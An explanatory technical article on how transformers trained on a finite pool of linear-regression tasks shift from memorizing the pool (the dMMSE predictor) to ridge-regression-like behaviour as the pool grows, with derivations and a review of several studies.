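# Finite task pools in in-context regression: when transformers memorize the pool and when they act like ridge regression

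## What is the experiment with a finite pool of regression tasks?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. To find out how far this ability reaches, researchers often study it on small artificial problems, commonly linear regression. The input contains pairs (x, y) that follow a linear rule, and the model has to predict y for a new x. In the finite-pool version of the experiment, every training rule comes from a fixed list. A model can do well in training by recognising which rule on the list is in use. It can also do fairly well by estimating the rule from the examples, which works for rules outside the list too. A small literature, beginning with a 2023 Stanford study, is about which method a trained model ends up using and why.

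### From translation prompts to regression

Interest in in-context learning came from language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports tests in which the model's input included demonstrations of a task, typically 10 to 100 of them, with no further training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model sees the French words for house and cat, each with its English translation, then the French word "chien", and continues with "dog". The paper points out that the model may have learned something new from the examples, or may have used them to look up one of the very many tasks already in its training data.

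*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a view close to the look-up explanation, in which the model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept they share, drawn from a stock of concepts it learned in training. If this fully explained in-context learning, a model should do badly on tasks unlike any in its training data. This matters in practice because training data contain only a limited and uneven sample of the tasks people want a model to do. For example, they include only some of the instructions people might give an AI assistant.

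Web text is poorly suited to settling the question because nobody can list the tasks in a web corpus or calculate the best possible answer to a prompt. Linear regression avoids both problems. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, call it "an ideal test-bed" because statisticians have long had several well-understood methods for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, likewise points out that the statistically natural answers are known.

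The model in these studies is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. At each position in a sequence, a transformer predicts the next item, and a mask keeps later items from influencing earlier predictions. In a language model the items are fragments of words, while in the regression studies they alternate between inputs and targets: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Garg and colleagues pad each number y with zeros to the length of the vector x, then feed both into the network through a learned linear map. The training is ordinary next-item training, except that squared error replaces the usual loss for words.

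### The design

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, introduced the finite pool as an object of study in its own right. Before training starts they draw M weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾, each with D coordinates, from a standard Gaussian (every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1). This list never changes during the run. One weight vector is one task, and the list is the task pool. They then generate each training sequence in the same way:

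1. Pick one vector w from the pool, with equal chances for all M.
2. Draw K fresh inputs x₁, …, x_K from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions.
3. Compute the targets y_k = w·x_k + ε_k, where each ε_k is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ².

The model receives the inputs and targets, but not w or any label identifying which pool vector produced the sequence. Most of the experiments use D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. Averaged over tasks, w·x has variance 8, which is 32 times the noise variance.

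The main model has the GPT-2 architecture with 8 layers, 128-dimensional embeddings and 2 attention heads. It trains for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. That is about 4 million sequences per vector for a pool of 32 vectors, about 125,000 for a pool of 1,024, and about 3,900 for a pool of 32,768. For the largest pool in the study, 2²⁰ or roughly a million vectors, it would be about 120. With the same number of training sequences, a larger pool therefore increases the variety of tasks but reduces the practice on each. To separate these two effects, Raventós and colleagues also enlarge the batch or lengthen the run while keeping the pool the same.

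Training reuses the M weight vectors but draws new inputs and noise from continuous distributions for each sequence, so no sequence occurs twice. "Memorizing" in this literature therefore means that the network has stored the M weight vectors, in some form, in its parameters, not that it has stored training data. Garg and colleagues ran a side experiment that instead repeated complete prompts from a fixed set. They needed about a million distinct prompts to come close to a model trained on new prompts at every step. A model in that experiment could in principle store whole sequences, inputs included, but storing sequences would be useless in the finite-pool design.

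The usual gap between training error and test error also disappears. Every batch is new, so the training loss estimates the error on unseen sequences from the same pool. The only way a model can fail to generalize here is on new weight vectors.

### The training loss and the two tests

Write S_k for what the model has received when it makes its k-th prediction, namely the k − 1 earlier pairs and the new input x_k, and write f_θ(S_k) for the prediction of a model with parameters θ. The training loss is

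$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f_\theta(S_k)-y_k\bigr)^2\right],\qquad w\sim\text{Uniform}\{w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}\},$$

where the expectation also runs over the inputs and the noise. One pass through the network thus solves K regression problems that share a weight vector and differ in how many examples they offer. The first prediction has none to go on. The sixteenth has fifteen.

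For half the terms in the loss, the examples cannot determine the answer. With D = 8, the weight vector has eight unknown coordinates, but the first eight predictions have at most seven examples each, so infinitely many weight vectors would fit those examples exactly even without noise. For these predictions, a good predictor has to use some expectation about which weight vectors are likely. The noise in y_k is independent of everything in S_k, so no predictor can achieve an average below σ² = 0.25 on any term.

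Raventós and colleagues evaluate a trained model twice with the same formula. For the in-pool test, they generate new sequences whose weight vector comes from the pool. For the new-task test, they draw the weight vector from the standard Gaussian, so it is almost surely not in the pool. Inputs and noise follow the same distributions in both tests, so any difference between the two scores must come from the weight vectors.

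Later papers have adapted this design. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, restate it in a general form, where a task is any function with parameters and training uses a finite set of such functions, sampled once from a wider distribution. They apply the same two tests to regression, a classification problem, and a problem of guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, keep the regression problem and both tests, but their main analysis replaces the transformer with kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They score only the prediction at the end of each sequence, so their errors are not directly comparable with an average over all positions.

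### Prior, posterior and Bayes-optimal

The prior is the probability distribution over possible weight vectors before any examples are seen. The posterior is that distribution updated on the examples, which raises the probability of vectors that make the observed targets likely and lowers the probability of vectors that make them unlikely. The Bayes-optimal predictor, calculated from the posterior, has the lowest average error of any predictor when tasks are drawn from the prior.

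Suppose a one-dimensional pool holds only two slopes, 1 and −1, with equal prior probability, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25. If the first example has x = 1 and y = 1.2, slope 1 misses the target by 0.2 and slope −1 misses it by 2.2, so this one example makes the odds about 15,000 to 1 in favour of slope 1. Now suppose the examples come from a slope of 0.2, which is not in the pool. The only candidates are still 1 and −1, and 1 is nearer to 0.2, so as examples accumulate the posterior settles on slope 1 and the predictions become confidently wrong.

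For squared error, the Bayes-optimal prediction is always a posterior mean. Raventós and colleagues derive this in their appendix, and Akyürek and colleagues give the same argument. Given a context S_k at position k, y_k is still uncertain, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is its mean. Because the noise averages to zero, that mean is ŵ·x_k, where ŵ is the posterior mean of w. This is true for every context and position, so predicting ŵ·x_k each time minimizes the whole loss.

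Only ŵ depends on the prior in this derivation. A uniform prior over the pool gives the memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). It averages the pool vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. A standard Gaussian prior gives ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Each predictor is optimal for one of the two tests, so "Bayes-optimal" is ambiguous in this experiment unless the prior is stated. Much of the argument about it depends on which prior a writer has in mind.

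### The puzzle

In most earlier work on in-context regression, the two priors were the same. Akyürek and colleagues drew a new Gaussian weight vector for every sequence, in both training and testing. Whatever noise level and spread of weight vectors they tried, the ridge penalty that best described the transformer's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one. Garg and colleagues also drew new vectors in their main runs, which used 20 dimensions and no noise, and trained their model on 32 million different weight vectors. Its error fell to 0.0006 after 40 in-context examples, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Under these conditions, matching ridge regression or least squares is exactly what lowers the training loss, so the model's generalization to new vectors needs no further explanation.

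Raventós and colleagues say that the earlier studies trained with unlimited task diversity, which is true of the main runs, but Garg and colleagues also tried fixed pools, with fresh inputs for every sequence. A pool of 1,000 vectors already gave some in-context learning, and with 10,000 the error came close to that of a model trained on unlimited tasks. To check whether memorizing the pool could explain this, they calculated the error of a model that always found the stored vector nearest to the true one. With 10,000 vectors that error is about 0.5, far worse than the trained model's, so they rightly concluded that look-up could not explain the result.

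They did not compare the model with the best predictor for the pool itself. In their noise-free setting, that predictor needs only one example from a pool task to make every later prediction exact, because two different weight vectors almost never give the same y for a random x. Least squares needs 20 examples. A model that behaved like least squares on pool tasks would therefore have had a much higher training loss than the best predictor.

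Raventós and colleagues made that comparison and got a strange result. The memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss, and the Gaussian plays no part in training once the M vectors have been drawn. Yet models trained on large enough pools come close to ridge regression on weight vectors that weren't in the pool, and they do worse than the memorizing predictor on the pool's own tasks. Gaussian noise can produce any targets, so every context has some probability under the pool, however tiny. The training objective therefore favors the memorizing predictor even on contexts from new vectors, where it gives the poor answers of the toy example because it treats a new slope as an odd-looking sample of an old one. But these contexts contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the loss barely constrains what the model does with them.

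Turnbull and Simon call generalization under these conditions "rather paradoxical". Wurgaft and colleagues split the problem into two questions. The first is why a model underfits when memorizing the pool almost always gives a lower loss. Limited capacity might explain this, but a model can underfit in many ways, so the second question is why it learns the predictor that fits the distribution the pool was drawn from.

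## What would the best possible predictor do?

With a finite pool, the optimal predictor has an exact formula, so we can measure how far a model departs from it. Raventós and colleagues give the formula under each prior, the pool and the Gaussian.

### From squared error to the posterior mean

Under squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean of the target, ŵ·x_k. Writing the error out shows how much any other prediction costs. Let m stand for that mean, m = E[y_k | S_k]. Any prediction f misses the target by f − y_k = (f − m) + (m − y_k). Squaring this and averaging over y_k gives

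$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-y_k)^2\mid S_k\bigr]=(f-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y_k\mid S_k).$$

The cross term 2(f − m)(m − y_k) disappears because m − y_k averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on f, so the best prediction is f = m. Any other prediction increases the expected squared error by (f − m)².

Now average over all contexts and positions. If f* is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the prior that generates the sequences, then

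$$L(f)=L(f^*)+\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(S_k)-f^*(S_k)\bigr)^2\right].$$

On sequences from the pool, f* is dMMSE, so a model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible value by its distance to dMMSE on those sequences. Raventós and colleagues divide both losses and distances by D when they plot them, so the equality also holds in their plots. A model therefore cannot match dMMSE's training loss while making different predictions on pool sequences. If it behaves like ridge there, its training loss exceeds dMMSE's by the distance between ridge and dMMSE.

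### Inserting the pool and the Gaussian

Given a weight vector w, each target y_j is Gaussian around w·x_j with variance σ². The inputs have the same distribution whatever w is, so their density cancels. Bayes' rule leaves

$$p(w\mid S_k)\;\propto\;p(w)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2\right).$$

The sum in the exponent is the total squared residual of w, a measure of how badly w fits the examples.

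Suppose first that p(w) gives probability 1/M to each pool vector. Write R_i for the total squared residual of the pool vector w⁽ⁱ⁾. The factor 1/M cancels, and the posterior mean is

$$\hat w^{\text{dMMSE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\exp(-R_i/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp(-R_l/2\sigma^2)}.$$

The weights π_i are a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Each pool vector's score is its negative total squared residual divided by 2σ². With σ² = 0.25, a vector whose total squared residual is larger by 1 gets a weight about 7.4 times smaller. Before any example arrives, every total squared residual is zero, so all weights equal 1/M and the estimate is the mean of the pool. The less noise there is, the more sharply the weights favour the best-fitting vector. For data without noise, *When can in-context learning generalize out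 of task distribution?* (2025) writes dMMSE as the pool vector with the smallest total squared residual.

For the Gaussian prior, p(w) is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2). Collect the earlier inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the earlier targets in a vector y. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Bigl(\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

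This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²I)w = Xᵀy, and hence

$$\hat w^{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The penalty on the squared length of w is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of each coordinate. The prior variance is 1 here, so the penalty is σ². Noisier data or a tighter prior would make it larger. Raventós and colleagues omit the factor ½ from both exponents in their appendix. This error would halve the posterior variance but does not change the posterior mean, so their ridge formula is correct.

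The penalty, which adds σ²I to XᵀX, has the same effect as adding D imaginary examples to the context, one along each coordinate axis, each with an input of length σ and a target of 0. These pull the estimate towards zero, and real examples gradually outweigh them. In the urn problem that Wurgaft and colleagues study alongside regression, the predictor that generalizes also adds imaginary balls to the observed counts.

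Both estimates multiply the new input x_k in the same way, and Turnbull and Simon point out that both use the context only through two totals, XᵀX and Xᵀy. The ridge formula shows this directly. For dMMSE, expand the total squared residual into ‖y‖² − 2w·Xᵀy + wᵀXᵀXw. The term ‖y‖² is the same for every pool vector, so it cancels in the softmax. With D = 8, the totals contain 44 distinct numbers, however many examples there are. Because both predictors use the same totals, Turnbull and Simon can also compare them term by term as polynomials in the context. Besides the totals, ridge needs only σ², while dMMSE needs every vector in the pool.

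### A pool of two slopes

We can compare the two formulas by hand on the earlier toy pool of two slopes, +1 and −1, with σ² = 0.25. If every input is 1 and we add no noise to the targets, each of the n examples has y = w. The total squared residual is n(w − 1)² for slope +1 and n(w + 1)² for slope −1. The difference is 4nw, and dividing it by 2σ² = 0.5 gives log odds of 8nw in favour of +1. The dMMSE estimate is therefore tanh(4nw), where tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The ridge estimate is nw/(n + 0.25). The table gives both estimates for w = 0.3, which is outside the pool, and w = 1, which is in it.

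| Examples seen | dMMSE, w = 0.3 | Ridge, w = 0.3 | dMMSE, w = 1 | Ridge, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the true slope is in the pool, dMMSE finds it almost exactly after one example, while ridge needs several more to overcome its pull towards zero. For w = 0.3, which is not in the pool, ridge does better, and dMMSE gets worse as it receives more data. With no examples, dMMSE predicts 0, and its squared error in the slope is 0.09. The error rises to 0.28 after one example and 0.49 after four. This happens because the posterior can only divide its weight between +1 and −1, and every target of 0.3 shifts more weight to +1, the nearer slope.

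Leaving out the noise makes ridge look slightly better than it is. With noise, its mean squared error for w = 1 would be 0.20 after one example and 0.06 after four. Only 0.04 of the 0.20 comes from the pull towards zero shown in the table.

### New vectors in eight dimensions

The same thing happens in the full experiment. Suppose the examples come from a new vector w*, and compare two pool vectors a and b. Because the inputs are standard Gaussian, the average squared residual of a is ‖w* − a‖² + σ², and likewise for b. The noise term cancels in the comparison. Each example therefore adds, on average,

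$$\frac{\lVert w^*-b\rVert^2-\lVert w^*-a\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

to the log odds in favour of a. The sum grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the whole weight eventually falls on whichever pool vector is nearest to w*. At σ² = 0.25, if a is closer than b by 1 in squared distance, fifteen examples favour it by an average of 30 in log odds, or about ten trillion to one.

How well the nearest pool vector approximates w* depends on how densely the pool fills the space. The estimates here come from a rough calculation, not a published result. The expected number of pool vectors within a distance r of w* is M times the Gaussian density at w* times the volume of a ball of radius r. In eight dimensions that volume grows as r⁸, so halving the distance to the nearest pool vector takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many vectors. For a new vector of typical length, the squared distance to the nearest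 pool vector is about 2 for a pool of 1,024, about 0.9 for 32,768 and about 0.4 for 2²⁰. The calculation treats the density as constant across the ball, which is reasonable for the larger pools but poor for very small ones.

With standard Gaussian inputs, predicting from the wrong vector adds the squared distance between that vector and the true one to the noise error. Ridge has an extra error of about 0.3 after fifteen examples, so even a predictor that always found the nearest of 32,768 stored vectors would have about three times ridge's extra error. Raventós and colleagues found that dMMSE is still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks at pool sizes near 2¹⁵. They also tested dMMSE on vectors partway between two pool members, with the length fixed at the average of the two members' lengths. At the midpoint, dMMSE failed for pools of 2⁵, 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁵ vectors.

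### How large must the pool be before the two agree?

The pool vectors are independent draws from the Gaussian prior. The numerator and denominator of dMMSE are sums over those draws, and ridge integrates the same quantities over the whole prior. By the law of large numbers, the dMMSE estimate for any fixed context therefore converges to the ridge estimate with probability 1 as the pool size M grows, a result that Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Ridge is therefore approximately optimal for a large enough pool. Carroll and colleagues add that at every finite M a predictor can still lower its training loss by specializing to the pool, but this raises its loss on other tasks.

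How large the pool must be depends on how much the examples narrow down the weight vector. Suppose the weight vectors that remain plausible after n examples hold a fraction 2^−I of the prior probability. A pool of M vectors then contains about M·2^−I of them by chance. If that number is large, the average over the pool approximates the integral well. If it is far below one, the plausible region normally contains no pool vector except the true one when the sequence comes from the pool. dMMSE then identifies the true vector on pool sequences but uses a poor substitute on new ones.

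The exponent I is approximately the mutual information between the weight vector and the examples, the average number of bits by which the examples narrow down w. For a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise it has a closed form, and since the logarithm of a determinant is a concave function, replacing XᵀX by its average nI_D (with I_D the identity matrix) can only make it larger:

$$I=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\log_2\det\!\left(I_D+\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\right)\;\le\;\frac{D}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

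With D = 8, σ² = 0.25 and the fifteen examples available at the last prediction, the bound is ½·8·ln 61 ≈ 16.4 nats (natural-log units of information), or about 24 bits. This corresponds to a pool of 61⁴ (nearly 14 million) vectors. Like the distance estimate, this is a rough calculation, not a result from the literature. Averaging over random inputs instead of using the bound lowers the figure to about 22 bits, or a little over 3 million vectors.

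At the last position, a pool of 32,768 vectors has on average about 0.01 vectors in the plausible region by chance. The largest pool that Raventós and colleagues tried, 2²⁰ vectors, has only about 0.3. An ideal observer with fifteen examples can therefore still tell pools far below 2²⁴ from a Gaussian, and the two predictors still disagree.

Information theorists have studied a closely related problem called soft covering. A sender picks one entry from a random list, the codebook, and transmits it through a noisy channel. Researchers ask how long the list must be for the output to look as though the input came from the full distribution. Cuff (2016), in *Soft Covering with High Probability*, proves that once the number of bits needed to index the list exceeds the mutual information by any fixed amount per symbol, the difference in output shrinks exponentially with the length of the entries,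 and that a random list is very unlikely to be an exception. With fewer bits than the mutual information, even a carefully chosen list fails. A different question for these shorter lists is whether the receiver can identify which entry the sender picked. This is packing, which *On the Strong Converse Exponent and Error Exponent* (2024) describes as the dual problem to soft covering. In the regression experiment, the pool is the codebook, the eight coordinates of w are the symbols, and the examples act as the channel.

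The match is not exact, because Cuff's theorems cover finite alphabets and become sharp only for long entries, whereas w has continuous values and only eight coordinates. His Gaussian examples show that the approximation can improve slowly above the threshold. The signal in these examples is 15 times as strong as the noise, and the theory requires more than 4 entries per dimension. Five per dimension still give a poor approximation in one and two dimensions, and 32 per dimension begin to look good in two. The corresponding threshold in the regression problem is about 7.8 per dimension. A pool of several million vectors is therefore better understood as the size at which agreement at late positions begins, not the size at which it is complete.

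The estimate also shows that agreement is harder to reach with less noise or a higher dimension. Carroll and colleagues use half the noise variance, σ² = 0.125, which raises the bound from about 24 to about 28 bits and multiplies the required pool by about 16. Dimension has a much larger effect. When Raventós and colleagues raise D from 8 to 16 and 32, they set the sequence length to 2D and scale the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio the same. The bound is then about 24, 48 and 96 bits, so the pool that dMMSE needs to agree with ridge grows exponentially with D. They hold the pool at 2²⁰ vectors and find that the distance between dMMSE and ridge on new tasks grows with the dimension, as the bound suggests. They explain that for large D the Gaussian weight vectors concentrate near a sphere, and the pool would have to cover a substantial part of it. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning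 by linear attention* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where its measure of reliance on memorized tasks falls very slowly for dMMSE as the pool grows relative to the dimension. Raventós and colleagues narrow the gap on new tasks with a smoothed version of dMMSE, which replaces every pool vector with a small Gaussian cloud.

dMMSE and ridge can also agree early in a sequence and disagree later in it. Each example provides at most ½·log₂ 33 ≈ 2.5 bits about the task vector, because it measures the vector along only one direction, so four examples provide at most about 10. After four examples, a pool of 32,768 still has at least 30 or so members in the plausible region, enough for dMMSE to be fairly close to ridge. For a pool of 32 vectors, two or three examples provide the 5 bits needed to identify the vector in use.

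### What ridge gives up on the pool

The training loss rewards a model for memorizing by the amount that ridge loses to dMMSE on pool sequences. At the last prediction this amount has a simple upper limit. Ordinary least squares, without a penalty, estimates w with an error whose covariance is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For n Gaussian examples with n > D + 1, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by n − D − 1. The resulting error in predicting w·x for a new input is

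$$\frac{\sigma^2D}{n-D-1}=\frac{0.25\times 8}{15-8-1}\approx 0.33.$$

Ridge is the best predictor when weight vectors come from the Gaussian, so its average error there cannot exceed that of least squares. Pool vectors are drawn from the same Gaussian, so this limit also holds for the pool when averaged over random choices of pool, though one small pool may deviate from it. dMMSE's error cannot fall below the noise variance of 0.25, so ridge's average error at the last position is at most 0.33 higher than dMMSE's. The 0.33 is also calculated from a textbook formula. It covers only one of the sixteen terms in the training loss and slightly overstates that one, because ridge's error above the noise is about 0.30.

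Earlier terms can be much larger. With n < 8 examples, the data give no information about 8 − n directions in weight space. Ridge estimates zero in each of them, which adds about 1 per direction to its error. After four examples its extra error is therefore at least about 4, sixteen times the noise variance. With a pool of 32 vectors, four examples are usually enough to identify the right one, so dMMSE avoids nearly all of this error. With 2²⁰ vectors, four examples leave a thousand or more candidates, and dMMSE does hardly better than ridge.

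At the first prediction, neither predictor has seen any examples. Ridge predicts zero and dMMSE predicts from the mean of the pool, so dMMSE's advantage is the squared length of that mean. This advantage averages 8/M for a pool of M tasks, which is 0.25 for 32 tasks and under 0.01 for 1,024.

Carroll and colleagues observe that for a vector in the pool, the dMMSE and ridge estimates both approach the truth as examples accumulate, so the two should differ most at early positions, especially up to k = D. This is true for small pools. As the pool grows, the early gap closes first, and memorizing then helps mainly near the end of the sequence. With 32,768 vectors, there are still enough examples by the last few positions to identify the right vector. Ridge's extra error there is at least as large as the noise variance, and dMMSE removes nearly all of it.

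## What do trained transformers do as the pool grows?

Raventós and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each pool size, up to 2²⁰ vectors. At every size, a transformer could get a lower training loss by memorizing the pool than by imitating ridge regression, but only the models trained on small pools achieved the full reduction.

After the standard amount of training, models match dMMSE for pools of up to about 2⁶ (64) vectors and get closer to ridge as the pool grows. The diversity threshold is the pool size above which further training on the same pool moves a model towards ridge instead of dMMSE. It is much higher, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768) vectors. With 1,024 vectors, for example, the model departs from dMMSE after standard training, but more training moves it back towards dMMSE.

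### A fixed amount of training

The standard run uses the 8-layer model and the settings given earlier (D = 8, K = 16, σ² = 0.25, and 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each). The learning rate rises during the first half of the run and falls during the second. Raventós and colleagues try peak learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 and keep the largest that gives stable training, which is nearly always 0.001.

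Transformers trained on pools of up to about 64 vectors have nearly the same error on the in-pool test as dMMSE, which has the lowest error possible there. Their predictions must also be close to dMMSE's, because any difference adds to the loss. On new vectors they do much worse than ridge, as dMMSE does.

When the pool has more than 64 vectors, the model's in-pool error rises above dMMSE's, and the model approaches ridge on both tests. Even a perfect memorizer would show some of this shift, since dMMSE also approaches ridge as the pool grows, but the model gets close to ridge at much smaller pool sizes. It does clearly better than dMMSE on new vectors, though its training loss is higher.

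The change is gradual. The gap becomes visible at roughly 64 vectors, but a stricter or looser standard for "matches" would give a different number.

Every model in the sweep trains on 128 million sequences, so increasing the number of vectors also reduces the number of sequences per vector. Either change could cause the drift.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a different setting, where a group of minor tasks shares a fixed 10 percent of the training data, so doubling the number of minor tasks halves the data for each one. As their number grows, the transformer switches between two modes of inferring the task, much as the regression models switch from memorizing the pool to ridge regression. Giving each task more data makes the switch happen at a larger number of tasks, and the study concludes that the shrinking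 data per task causes the switch, rather than the number of tasks itself. If the same were true of regression, extra training sequences would push the model towards dMMSE at every pool size.

### More sequences from the same pool

Raventós and colleagues checked this by increasing the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then 1,024, while keeping the pool and the 500,000 steps unchanged. They measured each trained model's distance to dMMSE and to ridge, both on pool sequences and on sequences from new vectors. They plotted each distance against pool size, with one curve per batch size.

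Below the threshold, as expected, more training sequences bring the model closer to dMMSE on pool sequences and, for pools between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴, move it further from ridge on both tests. In this range, extra data from the same pool therefore makes the model worse at new tasks. For pools of 2¹⁵ vectors or more, extra data brings the model closer to ridge on both tests. On the plot of distance to ridge, the large-batch curve is therefore higher than the small-batch curve just below the threshold and lower for larger pools. The diversity threshold is the pool size where the curves cross.

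The crossing is a better marker than any point on a single gradual curve because locating it requires no cutoff. It also helps separate two explanations of the drift, the number of vectors in the pool and the number of training sequences per vector. If the change of direction happened at a fixed number of sequences per vector, the curves for 512 and 1,024 sequences per batch would cross at a pool twice as large as the curves for 256 and 512. Instead, all of them cross between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. A factor of two is only one step in the sweep, so this check alone is coarse, but the crossing also stays in place for a smaller model that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to eight times as much data. Over this range, the change of direction depends on the number of vectors in the pool, regardless of how many sequences the model sees for each.

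Enlarging the batch makes each parameter update less noisy, while training for longer gives the model more updates, so the two could have different effects. Raventós and colleagues therefore also doubled the data by keeping the batch at 256 and training for 1 million steps. The distances changed in much the same way, and the curves for 500,000 and 1 million steps crossed at the same pool size. Since doubling the batch takes much less time, their later experiments measure the threshold as the pool size where the curves for batches of 256 and 512 cross at 500,000 steps.

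In a further control, they held the total at 128 million sequences and trained for 1 million steps of 128 sequences, 500,000 steps of 256, or 250,000 steps of 512. All three gave the same distances to dMMSE and to ridge at every pool size. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the number of sequences per task determines how the final model behaves, and that batch size and step count matter only through their product, at least within a reasonable range. This control cannot distinguish the effect of sequences per task from that of total sequences, because at a fixed pool size one is always the same multiple of the other.

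The threshold concerns the distance to ridge, which can shrink without the distance to dMMSE growing. An imperfectly trained model makes some errors unrelated to either predictor, such as inverting the matrix in ridge regression inaccurately, and further training that removes them can bring the model closer to both. Above the threshold, then, the extra data makes the models better at ridge regression, but they don't reach the lower training loss they could get by memorizing the pool.

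Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change would become abrupt if each vector had unlimited sequences, with models below the threshold going all the way to dMMSE and models above it all the way to ridge. They call this an algorithmic phase transition. They call their argument finite-size scaling, after the method physicists use to locate phase transitions from simulations too small to show a sharp one. They measured the models moving in opposite directions on the two sides of the threshold, but they extrapolated from a fourfold range of data in the main model to conclude that this movement would continue to the end. Much longer training could in principle overturn that conclusion.

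### Where the change falls in other experiments

The threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ applies to one model and one training recipe. It is lower for a smaller model and for a model trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. It stays in the same interval when Raventós and colleagues draw the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Carroll and colleagues repeated the sweep with a 2-layer, 2.65-million-parameter transformer and half the noise variance. Each of their pools contained all the smaller ones, so they could compare every model on sequences from the one vector that all the pools shared. At the end of training, models trained on pools of 128 or fewer vectors behaved like dMMSE, and models trained on pools of 362 or more behaved like ridge. Models trained on pools of 182 and 256 vectors were in between.

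Carroll and colleagues also call this boundary the task diversity threshold, but they locate it by where the models end up after one training schedule, not by where curves cross. By that method, the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues would have a wide transition starting near 2⁶, so the two reports disagree less than their thresholds of 2⁸ and 2¹⁴ suggest. The models and noise levels also differ, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

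A sweep over pool sizes at a fixed length of training is one slice through a larger map, which Wurgaft and colleagues drew by varying the pool size and the number of training steps together. They summarize each model h by its relative distance to the generalizing predictor G (ridge, in regression) and the memorizing predictor M:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}+1\right).$$

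Here d measures the difference between two sets of predictions. The ratio is 0 for a model identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for a model identical to the memorizing one. A model halfway between the two predictors has the same ratio as one that is equally far from both but not between them, so Wurgaft and colleagues also plot the absolute distances.

In regression, as in the urn and classification problems, a clear boundary divides the map into a memorizing region and a generalizing region. Larger pools move a model from the memorizing region to the generalizing one, while more training steps move it in the opposite direction at intermediate pool sizes. The pool size at which a sweep crosses the boundary therefore depends on how long the models train, so a figure such as 64 vectors is meaningful only alongside the number of training sequences, in this case 128 million.

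The drift towards ridge also occurs outside transformers. Turnbull and Simon ran the sweep with a random-features network, which computes a large set of random functions of the context and learns only how to combine them. On new vectors, its error follows dMMSE's up to a pool of 4 vectors, then moves towards ridge's until about 64. Beyond that, a modest gap to ridge remains, partly because the sequences are short.

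They use the same D = 8 and σ² = 0.25 as Raventós and colleagues, but each input coordinate has variance 1/8 instead of 1, so the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance rather than one thirty-second. With fifteen such examples, the information bound derived earlier falls from about 24 bits to about 12, or about 5,000 vectors. Even an ideal memorizer would therefore come close to ridge at much smaller pools than in the original experiment, so the pool sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable.

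### Vectors between two pool members

An average over new vectors doesn't show how a model's error depends on the position of the new vector relative to the pool. Raventós and colleagues looked at this by moving along a path from one pool vector to another. For a pair w⁽ⁱ⁾ and w⁽ʲ⁾, the test vector is

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\lVert w^{(i)}\rVert+\lVert w^{(j)}\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)w^{(j)}}{\lVert \alpha w^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)w^{(j)}\rVert},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

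The second factor gives the direction, and the first sets the length to the average of the two members' lengths. Without this correction, vectors near the middle of the path would be too short, because two random vectors in eight dimensions are roughly at right angles and their plain midpoint has only about 70 percent of their length. Predicting zero would then work fairly well there.

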